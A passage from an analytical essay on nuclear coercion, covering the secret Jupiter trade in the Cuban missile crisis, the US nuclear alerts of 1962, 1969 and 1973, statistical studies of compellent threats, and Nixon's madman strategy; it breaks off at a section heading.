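The evidence is Rusk's memory after 25 years, and Cordier, who died in 1975, could not confirm it. Even if Kennedy had the statement prepared, he might not have used it. But if the story is right, Robert Kennedy's "statement of fact" was less firm than it sounded. The president was like a version of Schelling's house buyer who had privately arranged a way to cancel his bet. Such an arrangement doesn't weaken the buyer's bargaining position as long as the seller doesn't know about it.

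### Why neither man would call it an ultimatum

Without a deadline, the Soviets could have finished their missiles behind the blockade. But once a deadline passed, Kennedy would have to act or visibly back down.

The private message reduced this danger because, if Sunday had passed without an answer, few Americans would have known that Kennedy had let a deadline slip. Calling it a request also helped Khrushchev, since Dobrynin said that his government would never accept an ultimatum. Austria's 48-hour ultimatum to Serbia in 1914, by contrast, was public and offered nothing in return for compliance.

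Private threats also carry risks. According to an argument published by History News Network, the Kennedys could not confirm that Khrushchev had received their message, and did not consider that Castro's forces might act independently. Robert Kennedy warned that if the Cubans were shooting at American planes, the Americans would shoot back, but that warning went to Moscow, which did not command the Cuban gunners. A 24-hour deadline is also risky when an ambassador has to report it by coded telegram. The two governments set up a direct hotline the following year.

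### Two events that neither leader ordered

A Soviet crew had shot down the U-2 that day. The Soviet defence minister reported in *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev* (1962) that two missiles of the 507th Anti-Aircraft Missile Regiment had hit the plane at 18.20 Moscow time, to stop the Americans getting photographs. The note was declassified in 2022, though an earlier copy was already in print. It does not name the officer who gave the order. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, regimental commanders in Cuba pressed to fire, and a call went to headquarters, where General Stepan Grechko was on duty. In the usual account, Grechko could not reach General Issa Pliev, the commander in Cuba, and gave permission himself.

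The next afternoon, in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, Malinovsky (1962) told Pliev that he had been "too hasty", because an agreement to avert an attack on Cuba was emerging, and ordered him to dismantle the missiles.

Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier that the United States would destroy any anti-aircraft site that shot down a U-2. When a site did so, Kennedy held back. This fits Pauly and McDermott's picture of the brink as a series of ledges, because he could still choose what to do after the accident. It also supports Reiter's argument that leaders in this crisis wanted to control the risk of escalation and were able to. But they controlled it only after a Soviet subordinate had killed an American without Moscow's approval, and Washington assumed that Moscow had ordered the attack.

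The submarine B-59 is a harder case. It was one of four Soviet submarines near Cuba that each carried a nuclear torpedo. American ships tracked it and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface, and it came up on the evening of 27 October with its batteries exhausted. The National Security Archive (2022) has published in English the only known public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard. He told a Moscow conference in 1997 that planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights and fired more than 300 cannon shells. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was blinded and shocked. Arkhipov said that Savitsky could have dived and concluded that he was at war, but did not say that Savitsky had called for the nuclear torpedo.

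Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine, said that Savitsky ordered a dive and the preparation of the torpedo, but that a signals officer was blocking the stairway. In his account, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky, and the order never reached the torpedo crew. According to Peace News, the historian Serhii Plokhy draws on two B-59 officers who recalled that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied before surfacing, then changed his mind. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire and only Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* tells this version but warns that the details are disputed.

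In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas), Sergey Radchenko objects that all this is contradictory oral history, and quotes another historian's view that the chance of nuclear war was "exceedingly small". The submarine commanders mentioned no such incident in their draft report from December 1962, although they had reason to hide one. It seems likely that for some minutes Savitsky believed he was under attack and wanted the torpedo ready, but how close he came to firing it is unknown.

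However dangerous the near-launch was, it gave neither side leverage, because Washington did not know about it and the crews kept it secret for decades. Both leaders did know about the U-2 shootdown, and Robert Kennedy used it that evening to argue that time was short.

### Weighing the threat and the trade

Those who think the threat ended the crisis can point to the balance of forces. More than 100,000 American troops were gathering in Florida for a possible invasion, and American nuclear forces had gone to the alert level DEFCON 2. The timing also supports their view. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali concluded that when Dobrynin's report arrived on 28 October, Khrushchev had already told his colleagues that he meant to retreat. If so, the secret promise about Turkey cannot have caused the decision, though it may have made the retreat easier to carry through. Khrushchev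 later called the promise "symbolic".

The case for the trade is stronger if the trade includes Kennedy's public promise not to invade Cuba. Radchenko and Zubok think Khrushchev sent the missiles partly because he feared an American invasion. The promise addressed that fear, at least formally, and gave Khrushchev a success to announce. It was also what he had asked for on 26 October. Malinovsky's telegram to Pliev is consistent with this account, since he wrote of an agreement that would avert an attack.

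Lebow and Stein think that combining the threat with the trade worked where compellence alone might have failed. They find it remarkable that Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that Moscow would "undoubtedly" respond in Europe if the Americans bombed Cuba, because admitting this made the threat to bomb less believable. They read his words as an appeal for help. But the words also fit a threat that leaves something to chance, and Kennedy may well have meant both.

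The critical-risk formula shows how a threat and a concession can work together when neither would work alone. Suppose that keeping the missiles was worth 10 to Khrushchev, withdrawing them for nothing was worth −10, and nuclear war was worth −1,000. He would then have stayed in the crisis until the risk of war reached about 2 per cent. If Kennedy's promises raised the value of withdrawing to 0, the limit would fall to about 1 per cent. At a risk of 1.5 per cent, he would therefore have withdrawn with the promises but not without them. Promises alone would not have worked, because with no risk of war he would still have preferred to keep the missiles.

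On the present evidence, fear of an attack made Khrushchev want to end the crisis quickly, and the no-invasion pledge gave him acceptable terms. The promise to remove the missiles from Turkey probably mattered less to his decision than to Kennedy's, because it let Kennedy meet Khrushchev's public demand of 27 October without attacking or appearing to yield. Nobody can know what Khrushchev would have done if Kennedy had refused both promises.

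The size of the risk is just as uncertain. Kennedy put the odds of war at "between one out of three and even", according to the Belfer Center. The American Scholar contrasts Plokhy's account of a near disaster with a book by the lawyer Theodore Voorhees, who thinks there was never much danger because neither leader wanted war. But Powell's theory already assumes that neither side wants war, so the leaders' reluctance does not settle how large the risk was.

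### What the secret taught

For years the public account of the crisis left out the trade. Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy aide, praised the president's "combination of toughness and restraint", and many people concluded that an opponent who faces enough resolve will back down without getting anything in return. The secrecy also hurt those who had suggested bargaining. Adlai Stevenson had raised the idea of giving up the Jupiter missiles, and in December 1962 a magazine quoted an unnamed official saying that Stevenson had "wanted a Munich". Kornbluh (2022), in *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson*, treats the episode as a warning for later confrontations.

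Lyndon Johnson, the vice president, was not among the nine people Bundy listed, so he probably did not know how the crisis had ended when he became president and escalated the war in Vietnam. The secret alone does not explain the escalation, because McNamara, Rusk and Bundy all knew about the Jupiters and still advised Johnson to escalate.

The secrecy of the trade also misled strategists. Schelling and others cited the crisis as evidence for brinkmanship in the 1960s, when only a small circle knew that Kennedy had made a concession to help end it. The crisis is much weaker evidence for the theory if both sides made concessions than if one side backed down under pressure.

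Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* notes that recent histories, by contrast, tend to treat the outcome as both a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe. Radchenko thinks this memory of the crisis helped make Joe Biden cautious with Russia over Ukraine. He considers that caution useful as long as it "does not paralyse will", and he credits Kennedy's firmness with making Khrushchev more willing to negotiate the 1963 nuclear test ban.

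## Do nuclear alerts and nuclear threats make opponents give way?

A government that wants to frighten a nuclear-armed opponent without fighting can put its forces on alert or threaten nuclear war. It may also hope that having nuclear weapons is enough. The best-known American alerts came in October 1962 and October 1973, and historians know a good deal about both. Political scientists have compared more than 200 threats made since 1918, but they disagree about whether nuclear states get their way more often than other states.

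### What an alert changes

The American scale of defence conditions, or DEFCONs, runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 when war is imminent. As the level rises, commanders cancel leave, recall crews and load nuclear weapons onto aircraft. They may send bombers to extra airfields, so that a few missiles cannot destroy them all, and keep some armed bombers in the air. These steps make a force harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so a government might order them even if it did not want to send a message.

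Alert measures also weaken safeguards. A weapon on a bomber at a civilian airport is much closer to accidental use than one in a guarded bunker. Tired crews do unfamiliar jobs in unfamiliar places. An opponent who sees bombers disperse cannot easily tell whether their owner fears an attack or is planning one, and may put its own forces on alert.

An alert costs little compared with a war, and a leader can cancel it, so it is a weak way to sink costs or tie a leader's hands. It works mainly as what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". If each of 1,000 armed aircraft had a one-in-a-million chance per day of starting a nuclear clash, a 30-day alert would carry a total risk of about 3 per cent. That is more than either country would accept in the earlier example of a dispute over an ally.

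### The alert of October 1962

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the record, October 24* (1962) records that all American forces were at DEFCON 3 that morning, two days after Kennedy's speech on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Strategic Air Command, which ran the air force's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, was to go to DEFCON 2 at ten o'clock. It kept about an eighth of its B-52 bombers in the air around the clock and spread about 180 smaller bombers across more than 30 airfields, many of them civilian.

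General Thomas Power, the commander of Strategic Air Command, then spoke to his crews over uncoded radio so that Soviet listeners could hear him. He told them that they were in an advanced state of readiness, and asked them to use calm judgement and check with headquarters when in doubt. He seems to have done this without asking Washington, so a general decided how openly the United States would advertise its nuclear readiness.

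The political scientist Scott Sagan studied air force records for his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a series of mishaps, most of them unknown to leaders in Washington at the time.

- On the night of 25 October a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm that rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear rockets. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. The intruder was probably a bear.
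- On 26 October the air force launched a test missile from Vandenberg, California, on its original schedule, although it had put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the same base because of the crisis.
- At Malmstrom in Montana, men rushing the first Minuteman missiles into service worked around safeguards against an unauthorised launch.
- On 27 October a U-2 on an air-sampling flight near the North Pole lost its way and flew over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it. The American fighters that went to protect it carried nuclear missiles because of the alert.

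Sagan concluded that large organisations cannot make such operations reliably safe, however many safeguards they add. More optimistic readers can point out that nobody detonated anything and that people on the spot corrected several of the errors. One alert is too little evidence to settle the dispute.

Of these mishaps, only the stray U-2 could have put pressure on Moscow, because the Soviets saw it. Khrushchev complained in his letter of 28 October that the Soviets might easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber, but by then he had decided to withdraw the missiles. The Soviet ships had turned back hours before DEFCON 2 took effect, so the alert cannot have caused that. It may have added to Khrushchev's fear of an attack during the next four days, but so did the troops gathering in Florida.

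### The alert of October 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to recover land they had lost in 1967. The United States armed Israel, and the Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria. Israel went on fighting after a ceasefire on 22 October and surrounded Egypt's Third Army. On 24 October the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, asked for American and Soviet troops to enforce the ceasefire.

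The OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, describes the following night in detail. The times of the two messages come from the Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*.

| Time in Washington | Event |
|---|---|
| 9.35 p.m., 24 October | Ambassador Dobrynin reads a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to Henry Kissinger, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser. |
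| About 10.40 p.m. | Kissinger, the defence secretary James Schlesinger and other officials meet at the White House without President Richard Nixon. |
| 11.41 p.m. | Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, orders American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3. |
| 11.55 p.m. | A message in Nixon's name goes to Sadat. |
| 5.40 a.m., 25 October | The Soviet embassy receives a reply to Brezhnev in Nixon's name. |
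| 8 a.m. | Kissinger briefs Nixon. |

Brezhnev proposed that the two countries enforce the ceasefire together. If Washington refused, he wrote, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Moorer thought the Soviets had planned this threat. Seven of their airborne divisions were on alert, and their supply flights to the Middle East had suddenly stopped, perhaps to free the planes to carry troops.

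Nixon was in the residence, distraught over Watergate. Kissinger asked Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, whether to wake him, and Haig said no. Kissinger suspected that Moscow was exploiting the president's weakness. Schlesinger later described the alert as a way of showing that the government could still react.

Strategic Air Command readied more than 1,000 aircraft. Officials worried that the Soviets would not notice the change in time, so they also moved aircraft carriers, recalled 75 B-52s from Guam and alerted an airborne division. Kissinger hoped to keep the alert from the American public, and Moorer assured him they could. This amazed Schlesinger, because the order meant telephoning reservists at home, and the radio was reporting the alert by morning.

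Nixon told reporters that he had ordered the alert himself. The Nixon Foundation (2014) repeats the version in his memoirs, in which he told Haig that words were not enough and that even "the shock of a military alert" might be necessary. In the OSD Historical Office's account, Haig told Nixon about the alert the next morning. Schlesinger remembered Haig going in and out of the meeting with the president's decisions. The official historians think that either Haig was pretending to relay them or Schlesinger misremembered.

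The Soviets detected the alert at once. Brezhnev had added the threat of unilateral action to the letter himself, as a bluff, and the Soviet military had no serious plans to intervene. Some of his colleagues in the Politburo, the Soviet leadership committee, wanted to mobilise in response, but he refused, saying, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first." He suspected that Nixon's nerves had given way under his troubles at home, but Nixon had probably slept through the decision to order the alert.

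The alert was harder to understand because the reply explaining American concerns reached the Soviet embassy about six hours after Moorer's order. Dobrynin (1973) noted in *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* that radio stations were already reporting the alert when Kissinger's deputy called him.

### Did the 1973 alert work?

No Soviet troops went to Egypt, and on 25 October the United Nations Security Council agreed to send peacekeepers instead. In a 1982 article Barry Blechman and Douglas Hart argued that the alert had helped. They thought it showed Moscow how much Washington had at stake and that sending troops would begin a series of events that might end in nuclear war. In their reading, Washington successfully used the threat that leaves something to chance.

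Lebow and Stein drew on interviews with former Soviet officials for *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994) and concluded that the alert was needless and dangerous. Their sources recalled that the Politburo was puzzled, because it had not decided to send troops and could not see what the Americans wanted it to stop doing. Washington soon pressed Israel to let supplies through to the Third Army, which gave Brezhnev much of what he had wanted. Radchenko's *Stumbling Toward Armageddon* (2018) likewise attributes the Soviet side of the confrontation to bad crisis management rather than a plan to undermine American influence.

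Blechman and Hart wrote before Soviet officials could speak freely, and the later evidence favours Lebow and Stein. Since nobody intended to intervene, the alert cannot have prevented an intervention. It could still have made Brezhnev less likely to act on his bluff, though his remark about Nixon suggests he was more puzzled than afraid.

The American officials could not have known any of this, and they may have had more to worry about than the letter. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reports that declassified CIA papers show American intelligence had detected a Soviet ship it thought was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. The officials' decision may have been reasonable given what they knew and still have had little effect on Moscow.

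The alert also carried the usual risk of accidents. Sagan reports that mechanics repairing an alarm at a base in Michigan accidentally set it off. B-52 crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines before the duty officer recalled them.

CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, has urged the United States to restore its ability to exercise or deploy nuclear forces visibly in a crisis. A visible alert is more likely to influence an opponent if a clear message comes with it. Moscow saw the American alert of 1973 within hours but did not know what it meant. The secret American alert of October 1969 was also unclear, because Nixon never explicitly linked it to a demand.

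### Counting threats

Two alerts are too few to show how nuclear pressure usually turns out. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) used a list of 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, some in words and others by moves such as troop exercises. Because states sometimes threatened jointly, the list contains 242 pairs of challenger and target. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not use force.

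Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and others 32 per cent. The rate was 16 per cent for nuclear-armed challengers whose targets had no nuclear weapons. After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann could not distinguish the success rates of nuclear and non-nuclear states. Nuclear states staged shows of force about as often as others (78 per cent of cases against 74 per cent).

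They explain this by arguing that nuclear weapons are a poor tool for taking what a challenger usually wants, such as territory or hostages. Using them would provoke an international backlash, and the challenger's survival is seldom at stake, so a target can assume that the challenger will not use them.

In *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (Good Authority, 2014), Matthew Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger used the same list but reached the opposite conclusion. Looking only at threats since 1945, they agreed that the success rates hardly differed, but found that nuclear states made far more threats per opportunity and so had far more successes. *Compelling with the Bomb*, a working paper by Downes and Glaser, counts only cases in which a state combined a demand with an explicit or tacit threat of nuclear use.

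| What the researchers counted | Nuclear states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Successful threats, 1918–2001 (Sechser and Fuhrmann) | 20% | 32% |
| Successful threats since 1945 (Kroenig and colleagues) | 10 of 49 (20%) | 16 of 69 (23%) |
| Threats made, per opportunity | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Successful threats, per opportunity | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 69,000 |
| Successful threats of nuclear use since 1945 (Downes and Glaser) | 3 of 10 (30%) | – |

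The gap between 20 and 32 per cent is mostly a difference between periods. If both teams counted in the same way, non-nuclear states succeeded in about 46 of 124 threats (37 per cent) before the end of the Second World War, but in only 23 per cent afterwards. Comparing only threats made since 1945 is fairer, and in that period nuclear and non-nuclear states did about equally well.

It is also imprecise. If each threat is treated as independent, the figures of 10 in 49 and 16 in 69 are compatible with anything from nuclear weapons lowering the success rate by 18 percentage points to raising it by 12. In Trager, Beardsley and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-15* (2020), a set of reviews of the book with a reply, Kyle Beardsley warns against treating the lack of a correlation as proof that nuclear weapons have no coercive value.

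### How coding changes the answer

Because there are so few successes, the success rate depends heavily on how individual cases are counted. In 1994 Britain, France and the United States jointly demanded that Serb forces withdraw heavy guns from around Sarajevo. This appears on the list as three successes, and joint failures are also counted several times. If each joint threat counts once, nuclear states succeeded in 7 of about 40 threats, or a little under 18 per cent.

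A deeper problem is that targets may comply for reasons other than the threat. In the Suez crisis of 1956, the Soviet premier sent Britain and France letters that hinted at rocket attacks, and the two countries withdrew. Sechser and Fuhrmann count two Soviet successes, although they call the effect of nuclear weapons there ambiguous. Downes and Glaser count a failure, because they think Britain and France very probably withdrew for other reasons. They judge the 1973 case in the same way. Sadat dropped his request for American and Soviet troops after a message in Nixon's name raised the prospect of the two nuclear powers confronting each other on Egyptian soil. If Downes and Glaser counted every case in which the target complied as a success, whatever its reasons, their success rate would rise from 30 to 50 per cent.

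The three threats counted as successes are the American threat to Japan after Hiroshima in 1945, the American threat over Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat in 1969 that brought China back to talks about their border. The first followed an actual nuclear attack, so it is a poor guide to whether threats alone work. Beardsley points out that the Soviet Union could be seen as the successful challenger in Cuba, because Kennedy also made concessions.

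The older data sets that Downes and Sechser criticised cause more confusion. One of them records the Congo hostage rescue of 1964 as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though Washington made no threat against Moscow. Many studies count the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count the ultimatum before it as a failure, because Iraq left Kuwait only when the coalition drove it out. Kroenig's best-known study, which found that the side with more nuclear weapons tends to win crises, used this older kind of data.

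Sechser and Fuhrmann's list leaves out most nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser found nuclear signals in only 6 of its 50 or so threats by nuclear states. Most of the list therefore tests whether owning nuclear weapons helps a state that makes ordinary threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann say this was deliberate, because many writers claim that the weapons influence every dispute even when nobody mentions them. Their results are good evidence against that claim, but weaker evidence about alerts and explicit threats.

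### Which disputes turn into threats

Selection is a more serious problem, as it was in the research on audience costs, because states choose when to make threats and when to resist them.

Suppose that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state each want something from 100 neighbours. The non-nuclear state's neighbours ignore its private requests, so it makes 100 public threats, and 30 succeed. The nuclear state's neighbours are more nervous, and 60 of them concede in private. It threatens the other 40 publicly, and 8 give way. A dataset of public threats would record a success rate of 30 per cent for the non-nuclear state and 20 per cent for the nuclear one, even though the nuclear state got its way 68 times and the other only 30.

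Sechser and Fuhrmann found no measurable sign that nuclear states chose harder disputes. Territory or leadership was at stake in 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands, compared with 72 per cent of other states' demands. Many of the nuclear states' failed demands were ones the target could have met with little material loss, such as the release of the American hostages in Iran. A statistical model that estimated both the chance of a threat and the chance of its success gave the same result. Sechser and Fuhrmann also examined territorial disputes in which one side acquired nuclear weapons partway through, since any later concessions should have been visible. Downes and Glaser add that a target has little reason to concede before it receives a threat, and that they know of no large concession made before one.

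Kroenig and colleagues instead conclude that nuclear states gain because they make threats more often, about 16 times as often as other states in their data. But the United States made 17 of the 49 threats, and a country with forces all over the world would probably make more threats even without nuclear weapons. When Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for other causes of crises, they found that nuclear states were no more likely than other states to make threats.

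Kroenig and colleagues reply that the same countries behave differently depending on their relative nuclear strength. In the list they use, nuclear states threatened weaker nuclear powers or non-nuclear states 49 times and never threatened a state with a larger arsenal. But they had few chances to do so, since no country had more nuclear weapons than the United States until the late 1970s. The list also omits the Soviet demands of 1958 and 1961 that the Western powers leave West Berlin, which Downes and Glaser count as nuclear threats against a stronger power. If these were added, it would no longer be true that such threats never happen, though both failed.

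One form of selection is harder to rule out, because states choose whether to build nuclear weapons. Beardsley suggests that unusually ambitious governments, or those that have struggled to coerce others, may be the ones that build them. If so, the average success rate of nuclear states could hide a real benefit from having the weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann answer that most nuclear states seem to have feared blackmail more than they hoped to practise it, and agree that the idea needs more study.

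In Downes and Glaser's theory, the less committed states drop out as a crisis grows more dangerous, and those that remain tend to be well matched. If both sides knew about the nuclear weapons from the start, the balance of weapons has already influenced who stayed, so it no longer predicts who will win. The outcome then depends on what happens during the crisis, including costly signals such as alerts. But when a threat takes its target by surprise, the target has not yet taken the weapons into account, so a challenger with a large nuclear advantage should be more likely to succeed.

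Japan in 1945 fits the surprise account, and Cuba partly does, since Khrushchev had expected to finish his missile bases before anyone noticed. Of the six threats assigned purely to selection, one succeeded. These numbers illustrate the theory more than they test it. Downes and Glaser's *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), a later version, appeared in *Security Studies* in June.

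### When might a nuclear threat work?

In his review in Trager and colleagues, Reiter accepts that most nuclear threats are not credible, but asks whether they might work in rare cases. He thinks they have the best chance when the coercer's stakes are very high, its nuclear advantage is overwhelming, and it demands a return to the previous situation. His example is an American threat against North Korea after it had seized South Korean land. He also notes that Sechser and Fuhrmann themselves allow that brinkmanship played some part in two cases, the Cuban missile crisis and Israel's apparent nuclear signalling in 1973, which may have encouraged Washington to send Israel weapons.

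Reiter also warned that such threats might raise the risk of a pre-emptive or accidental nuclear war. This warning is in tension with his later argument in *Untied Hands* that crises carry only trivial risks of inadvertent war. Sagan's evidence gives some support to the earlier warning, since loaded weapons and tired crews make errors more dangerous, but the risk per alert remains unknown.

Sechser and Fuhrmann agree in their reply that high stakes would help, but they expect nuclear threats to work better for states with weak conventional forces. If Indian troops were marching on Islamabad, they write, India would have to take a Pakistani nuclear threat seriously. That threat would be close to deterrence, because Pakistan would be defending its own survival.

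Their data stop in 2001. Russia has since made many more nuclear threats, including 135 between February 2022 and December 2024, according to a Voice of America count cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Some commentators say these threats kept Western governments from helping Ukraine to win, while others worry more that too little caution could lead to nuclear war. The threats mostly aimed to deter others from intervening, so they cannot settle how often compellence works.

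## Does it help a leader to seem mad?

Many nuclear threats fail because the opponent doesn't believe that a sane leader would carry them out. A leader might therefore gain by seeming not quite sane. This idea, known as madman theory, dates back at least to Machiavelli, who wrote in 1517 that it is sometimes "a very wise thing to simulate madness".

Daniel Ellsberg gave the first full account of how seeming mad can help a leader in "The Political Uses of Madness", a public lecture in Boston in March 1959, which McManus (2019) discusses in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*. He imagined a blackmailer who threatens war unless his victim gives in. If war would do great harm to both, the blackmailer does better when he is "convincingly mad", which Ellsberg said he could be in two ways. He may be unpredictable, so that the victim thinks he is "at least 1% likely to do anything". Or he may be consistent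 but have strange preferences, so that he does not mind the harm war would do him or will accept nothing less than total victory.

In the game of Chicken, if Player 1 comes to believe that Player 2 would feel a war as a loss of only 0.5, less than the 1 it would lose by holding back, Player 2's threat becomes credible. Someone who ignores costs needs no treaty, bet or machine to bind him, because he would want to carry out the threat anyway. An unpredictable blackmailer only needs his victim to see a small chance that he will act. If war would be a thousand times worse for the victim than giving in, a chance of about one in a thousand is enough, and Ellsberg's 1 per cent is ten times that.

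Schelling wrote that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities" in some conflicts. His example was mental patients who get their way because the staff believe their threats to harm themselves.

A sane leader who pretends to be mad has not bound himself to anything. He is like a government that claims to own a doomsday machine it never built, and the tactic fails if the opponent sees through the pretense.

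Neither man recommended the tactic to American presidents. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the lecture as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave. The historian Jeffrey Kimball found no member of their circle who advocated a madman strategy in the late 1950s (*Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, History News Network).

### Nixon's attempt

H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon's chief of staff, published the best-known description of the tactic in his 1978 memoir. He recalled Nixon saying he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to stop the war. Nixon's aides would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, could not be restrained when angry, and had "his hand on the nuclear button". In Haldeman's account, Nixon predicted that Ho Chi Minh would then be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

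A 1972 remark by Henry Kissinger supports Haldeman's recollection. Kissinger told a Pentagon official that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'". The National Security Archive (2023) published the remark in a collection based on research by Kimball and William Burr.

Kimball thinks Nixon learned the approach from politicians, not theorists. Nixon admired Nikita Khrushchev's reputation for rashness, and as vice president he came to believe that Dwight Eisenhower's nuclear warnings to China ended the Korean War. State Department staff looked into that story in 1965 and found no record of a warning as specific as the one Eisenhower remembered. Burr and Kimball think other considerations mattered far more to Mao Zedong.

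When Nixon took office in January 1969, he wanted North Vietnam to accept his terms and hoped the Soviet Union would pressure its ally. That March, Kissinger wrote that the administration had to make the Soviets worry that "we are losing our patience and may get out of control".

| Date in 1969 | Step |
|---|---|
| From spring | The navy practises laying mines in the Philippines, so that Hanoi will think it is about to mine North Vietnam's ports. |
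| 15 July | Nixon asks a French intermediary, Jean Sainteny, to warn Hanoi that without a settlement by 1 November he will "resort to any means necessary". |
| September | Aides planning Duck Hook, a mining and bombing offensive for early November, include two options for using nuclear weapons. |
| October | Nixon drops Duck Hook and orders a secret nuclear alert instead. |
| 12–13 October | The alert begins. Bombers stop routine flights so that more of them are ready to take off. |
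| 20 October | An American destroyer shadows the Soviet merchant ship *Svirsk*, part of an operation against ships bound for North Vietnam. |
| 27–30 October | B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons fly towards the Soviet Union in an operation called Giant Lance. |
| 1 November | The deadline passes, and the threatened offensive does not happen. |

Nixon dropped Duck Hook partly because he feared the reaction at home. Huge antiwar demonstrations were due in October and November, and he told Kissinger that an escalation between them might produce "horrible results". Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, also warned that the US might lose more than 100 aircraft in five days under a similar plan from the Joint Chiefs. The alert put fewer aircraft at risk, and Nixon could hide it from voters.

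*The Madman Myth* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) reports that the Giant Lance alert called for 18 bombers to fly straight towards the Soviet Union, turn back just short of its airspace and circle near the border for several days. Just before the alert began, Nixon instructed Kissinger to shake his head and tell Ambassador Dobrynin that the president was "out of control".

### Why Moscow did not respond

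The alert was a weak signal. The Joint Chiefs told commanders to take steps that the Soviets could detect but would not find threatening, and left the official alert level unchanged. Nobody told Strategic Air Command what the alert was for. Its officers guessed that it was related to Vietnam, but Soviet officers had less information from which to guess its purpose.

Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri write in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that Nixon meant the alert to show Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War. But they found that officials resisted some of his orders, ignored others and carried out many only in part, while commanders pursued some with extra vigour because doing so suited their organisations. The details of the alert therefore reflected the commanders' interests as well as the president's strategy.

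Burr and Kimball have found no Soviet evidence, including in Dobrynin's memoirs, that Moscow was aware of the 1969 alert. Sechser and Fuhrmann, citing earlier work by Burr and Kimball, write that the Soviets were at best confused by it and at worst took it for a bluff. American intelligence looked for reactions and noticed Soviet ships in the Red Sea reversing course on 21 October. The government has kept most of the intelligence report secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the ships were responding to the alert. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that even State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not give a definitive account of the alert's purpose.

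Part of Nixon's message got through. Dobrynin reported to Moscow on the president's "growing emotionalism and lack of balance" over Vietnam. But neither Soviet policy on the war nor Hanoi's position in the Paris talks changed. Nixon turned to a slower strategy of withdrawing American troops while strengthening the South Vietnamese army.

In an interview in Chakraborty's *Is Trump practising the madman theory?*, McManus says Nixon's attempt to seem mad failed because he did not act madly often enough for anyone to believe it. She says the Soviets even regarded him as their favourite American president to work with.

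Sagan and Suri object that the madman theory assumes an opponent will respond calmly and rationally to a show of irrationality (Common Dreams, 2005). If Soviet leaders had really thought Nixon was about to attack, they might have put their own forces on alert or fired first.

The alert also overlapped with High Heels, a worldwide exercise in nuclear war procedures. An intelligence official warned of "a hazardous situation" if the Soviets overheard a practice order to use nuclear weapons while American forces were actually moving. Laird limited the exercise to officials in the Washington area.

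### A madman's promise to stop

The central objection to madman theory is that a leader who seems mad has trouble reassuring his victim. A threat works only if giving in is safer than resisting, so the leader must also convince the victim that he will not attack if the victim complies. That promise is hard to trust when it comes from someone mad enough to start a nuclear war over a small dispute.

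Suppose the target would lose 10 by giving in and 1,000 in a war. Let *p* be the chance of war if it resists and *q* the chance of war if it gives in. Its expected loss is 1,000*p* if it resists and 10 + 1,000*q* if it gives in, so it should give in only if *p* − *q* is more than 1 percentage point.

| How the target sees the leader | *p* | *q* | Average loss from resisting | Average loss from giving in | Better choice |
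|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sane | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5 | 11 | Resist |
| Mad about this issue only | 3% | 0.1% | 30 | 11 | Give in |
| Mad about everything | 5% | 4.5% | 50 | 55 | Resist |

The target thinks the third leader is ten times as likely as the first to start a war if it resists, but it has no more reason to obey him because he might also attack if it complies. Similarly, Ellsberg's blackmailer who might do anything might attack a victim who has paid.

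A state facing a leader who seems mad has reason to arm itself, look for allies or strike first, so a reputation for madness could cause the wars it was meant to prevent. *Crazy Like a Fox?*, the abstract of a talk at CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai, makes the same objection, arguing that perceived madness makes threats more credible but promises of peace less credible, especially when the reputation is very strong.

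### What the studies found

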